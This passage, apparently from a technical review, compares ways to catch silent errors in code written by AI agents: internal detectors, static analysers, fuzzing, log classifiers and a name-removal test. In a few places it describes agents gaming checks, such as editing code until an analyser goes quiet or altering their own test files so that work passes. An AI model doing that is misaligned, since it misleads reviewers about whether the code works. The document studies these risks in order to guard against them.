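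The resources these checks require are hard to compare because the reported figures cover different work. The internal detector of Jiang and colleagues takes milliseconds to run, but its training set contained 133,009 agent runs. Strengthening the tests for one benchmark task cost Yu and colleagues $4.98, and *PatchBench* fuzzed each vulnerable program for 20 minutes. The figures for the detector and the strengthened tests also leave out the computing time a project would need for every later change.

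A static analyser is the easiest of the four checks to add, but much of its output concerns problems other than silent errors. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran the analyser SonarQube on 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that maintainers had already merged. Most of the issues the fixes introduced were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. Bugs were less common, though often severe.

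Only internal checks can read the model's hidden states before the code is finished, but an early warning doesn't strictly require them. Shi and Assunção trained classifiers on the words in agents' logs and tested them on 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20. The best simple classifier they tried had an AUC of about 0.63, which is too low to be much use. They point out that a predictor can act only on an unfinished run, so tests that include short, easy runs can make it look more useful than it is.

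A reference program helps fuzzing only if the check compares behavior. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in text from the developers' fix, some by changing a different part of the program, so a check that required the same edit would reject all 45.

The same work separates checks that an agent can use while coding from those that a project reserves for the final decision. If an agent edits its code until Semgrep reports no warnings, the absence of warnings is no longer independent evidence that the code is safe. The same would be true of a probe if the agent received its score. A project that gives the agent three of these checks therefore has good reason to withhold the fourth.

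A check is also less reliable if the agent can change it. In some early experiments on automatic repair, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was used in deciding whether it passed its own tests. An agent that can edit its test file can likewise affect its own result. The project should restore the original tests before running them.

### Turning a heuristic into a test

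An internal finding could be useful even to a team that never runs a probe. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that small models often follow a name or comment that contradicts the code. A team that knows this can look for the same conflict from outside, with any model. Take this function:

```python
# Check whether n is odd
def is_odd(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

A renaming test would work like this:

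1. Make a copy without the comment and replace the names with neutral ones, such as `f1` and `a`.
2. In separate sessions, ask a model what each version returns for the same inputs.
3. Repeat this several times for each version, because a model's answers also vary by chance.
4. Keep the inputs on which the two versions consistently get different answers.
5. Run the code on those inputs, and ask someone who knows the task which value is right.

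For the input 4, a model that relies on the name will answer False for the original and True for the copy. The code returns True. The test doesn't show whether the name or the code is wrong, but it gives a reviewer an input for which the code's output doesn't match the name.

The replacement names should be short and easy to tell apart, because names that look alike can confuse a model even when the original names were accurate.

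Two benchmarks already use parts of this procedure. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) renames variables, gives the new version to a separate instance of the model, and checks whether the tests it writes are as good as before. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) renames only one variable, method or parameter in each program, which would help a team find the name that causes the problem.

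Both benchmarks measure how sensitive a model is to changes in names. To find out whether a project's existing names are misleading the model, developers should remove names rather than invent deceptive ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) warns that testing with confusing names is a stress test and doesn't show how often models fail in real projects.

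A similar method could catch mistakes that come from the wording of the task. For the odd-position loop, a team could have one session write the function from "the odd values at even positions" and another from "the odd values at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on". A fuzzer could then run both programs on random lists and compare their outputs. If the first wording led the model to start at position 1 and the second didn't, the outputs would differ on most lists. The team wouldn't need a correct program in advance, but whoever rewords the task would have to understand it.

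The same finding suggests that when a change alters what a function does but not its name or comment, or the reverse, reviewers should ask for a test on an input where the two readings give different answers. For the odd-position loop, [5, 8, 7, 1] would be such an input, but [3, 3] would not.

A script could find some of these cases by listing functions whose code changed while their comments stayed the same. It would produce many false alarms, since most edits don't make a comment wrong. It would also miss subtler conflicts, such as a comment that was already incomplete before the change.

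Nobody appears to have measured whether either method catches more silent errors.

The evidence for aiming tests at likely mistakes in general is better. *Probe to Generate* uses altered versions of a program to find gaps in benchmark tests. In three runs, it added 973 to 1,042 tests across 203 to 214 tasks, and the share of tasks that agents appeared to solve fell by 6.2–7.1% on average. The targets came from the altered programs, though, not from anything inside a model.

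Researchers could measure the value of an internal finding by taking agents' changes that pass the project's tests and running three new sets of tests, equal in size, on each change. The first set would be ordinary tests, the second would target conflicts found by renaming, and the third would target habits found inside the model. Researchers would then use hidden tests and human review to count the silent errors each set caught and the correct changes it rejected. If the third set did no better than the second, there would be little reason to look inside the model for this purpose.
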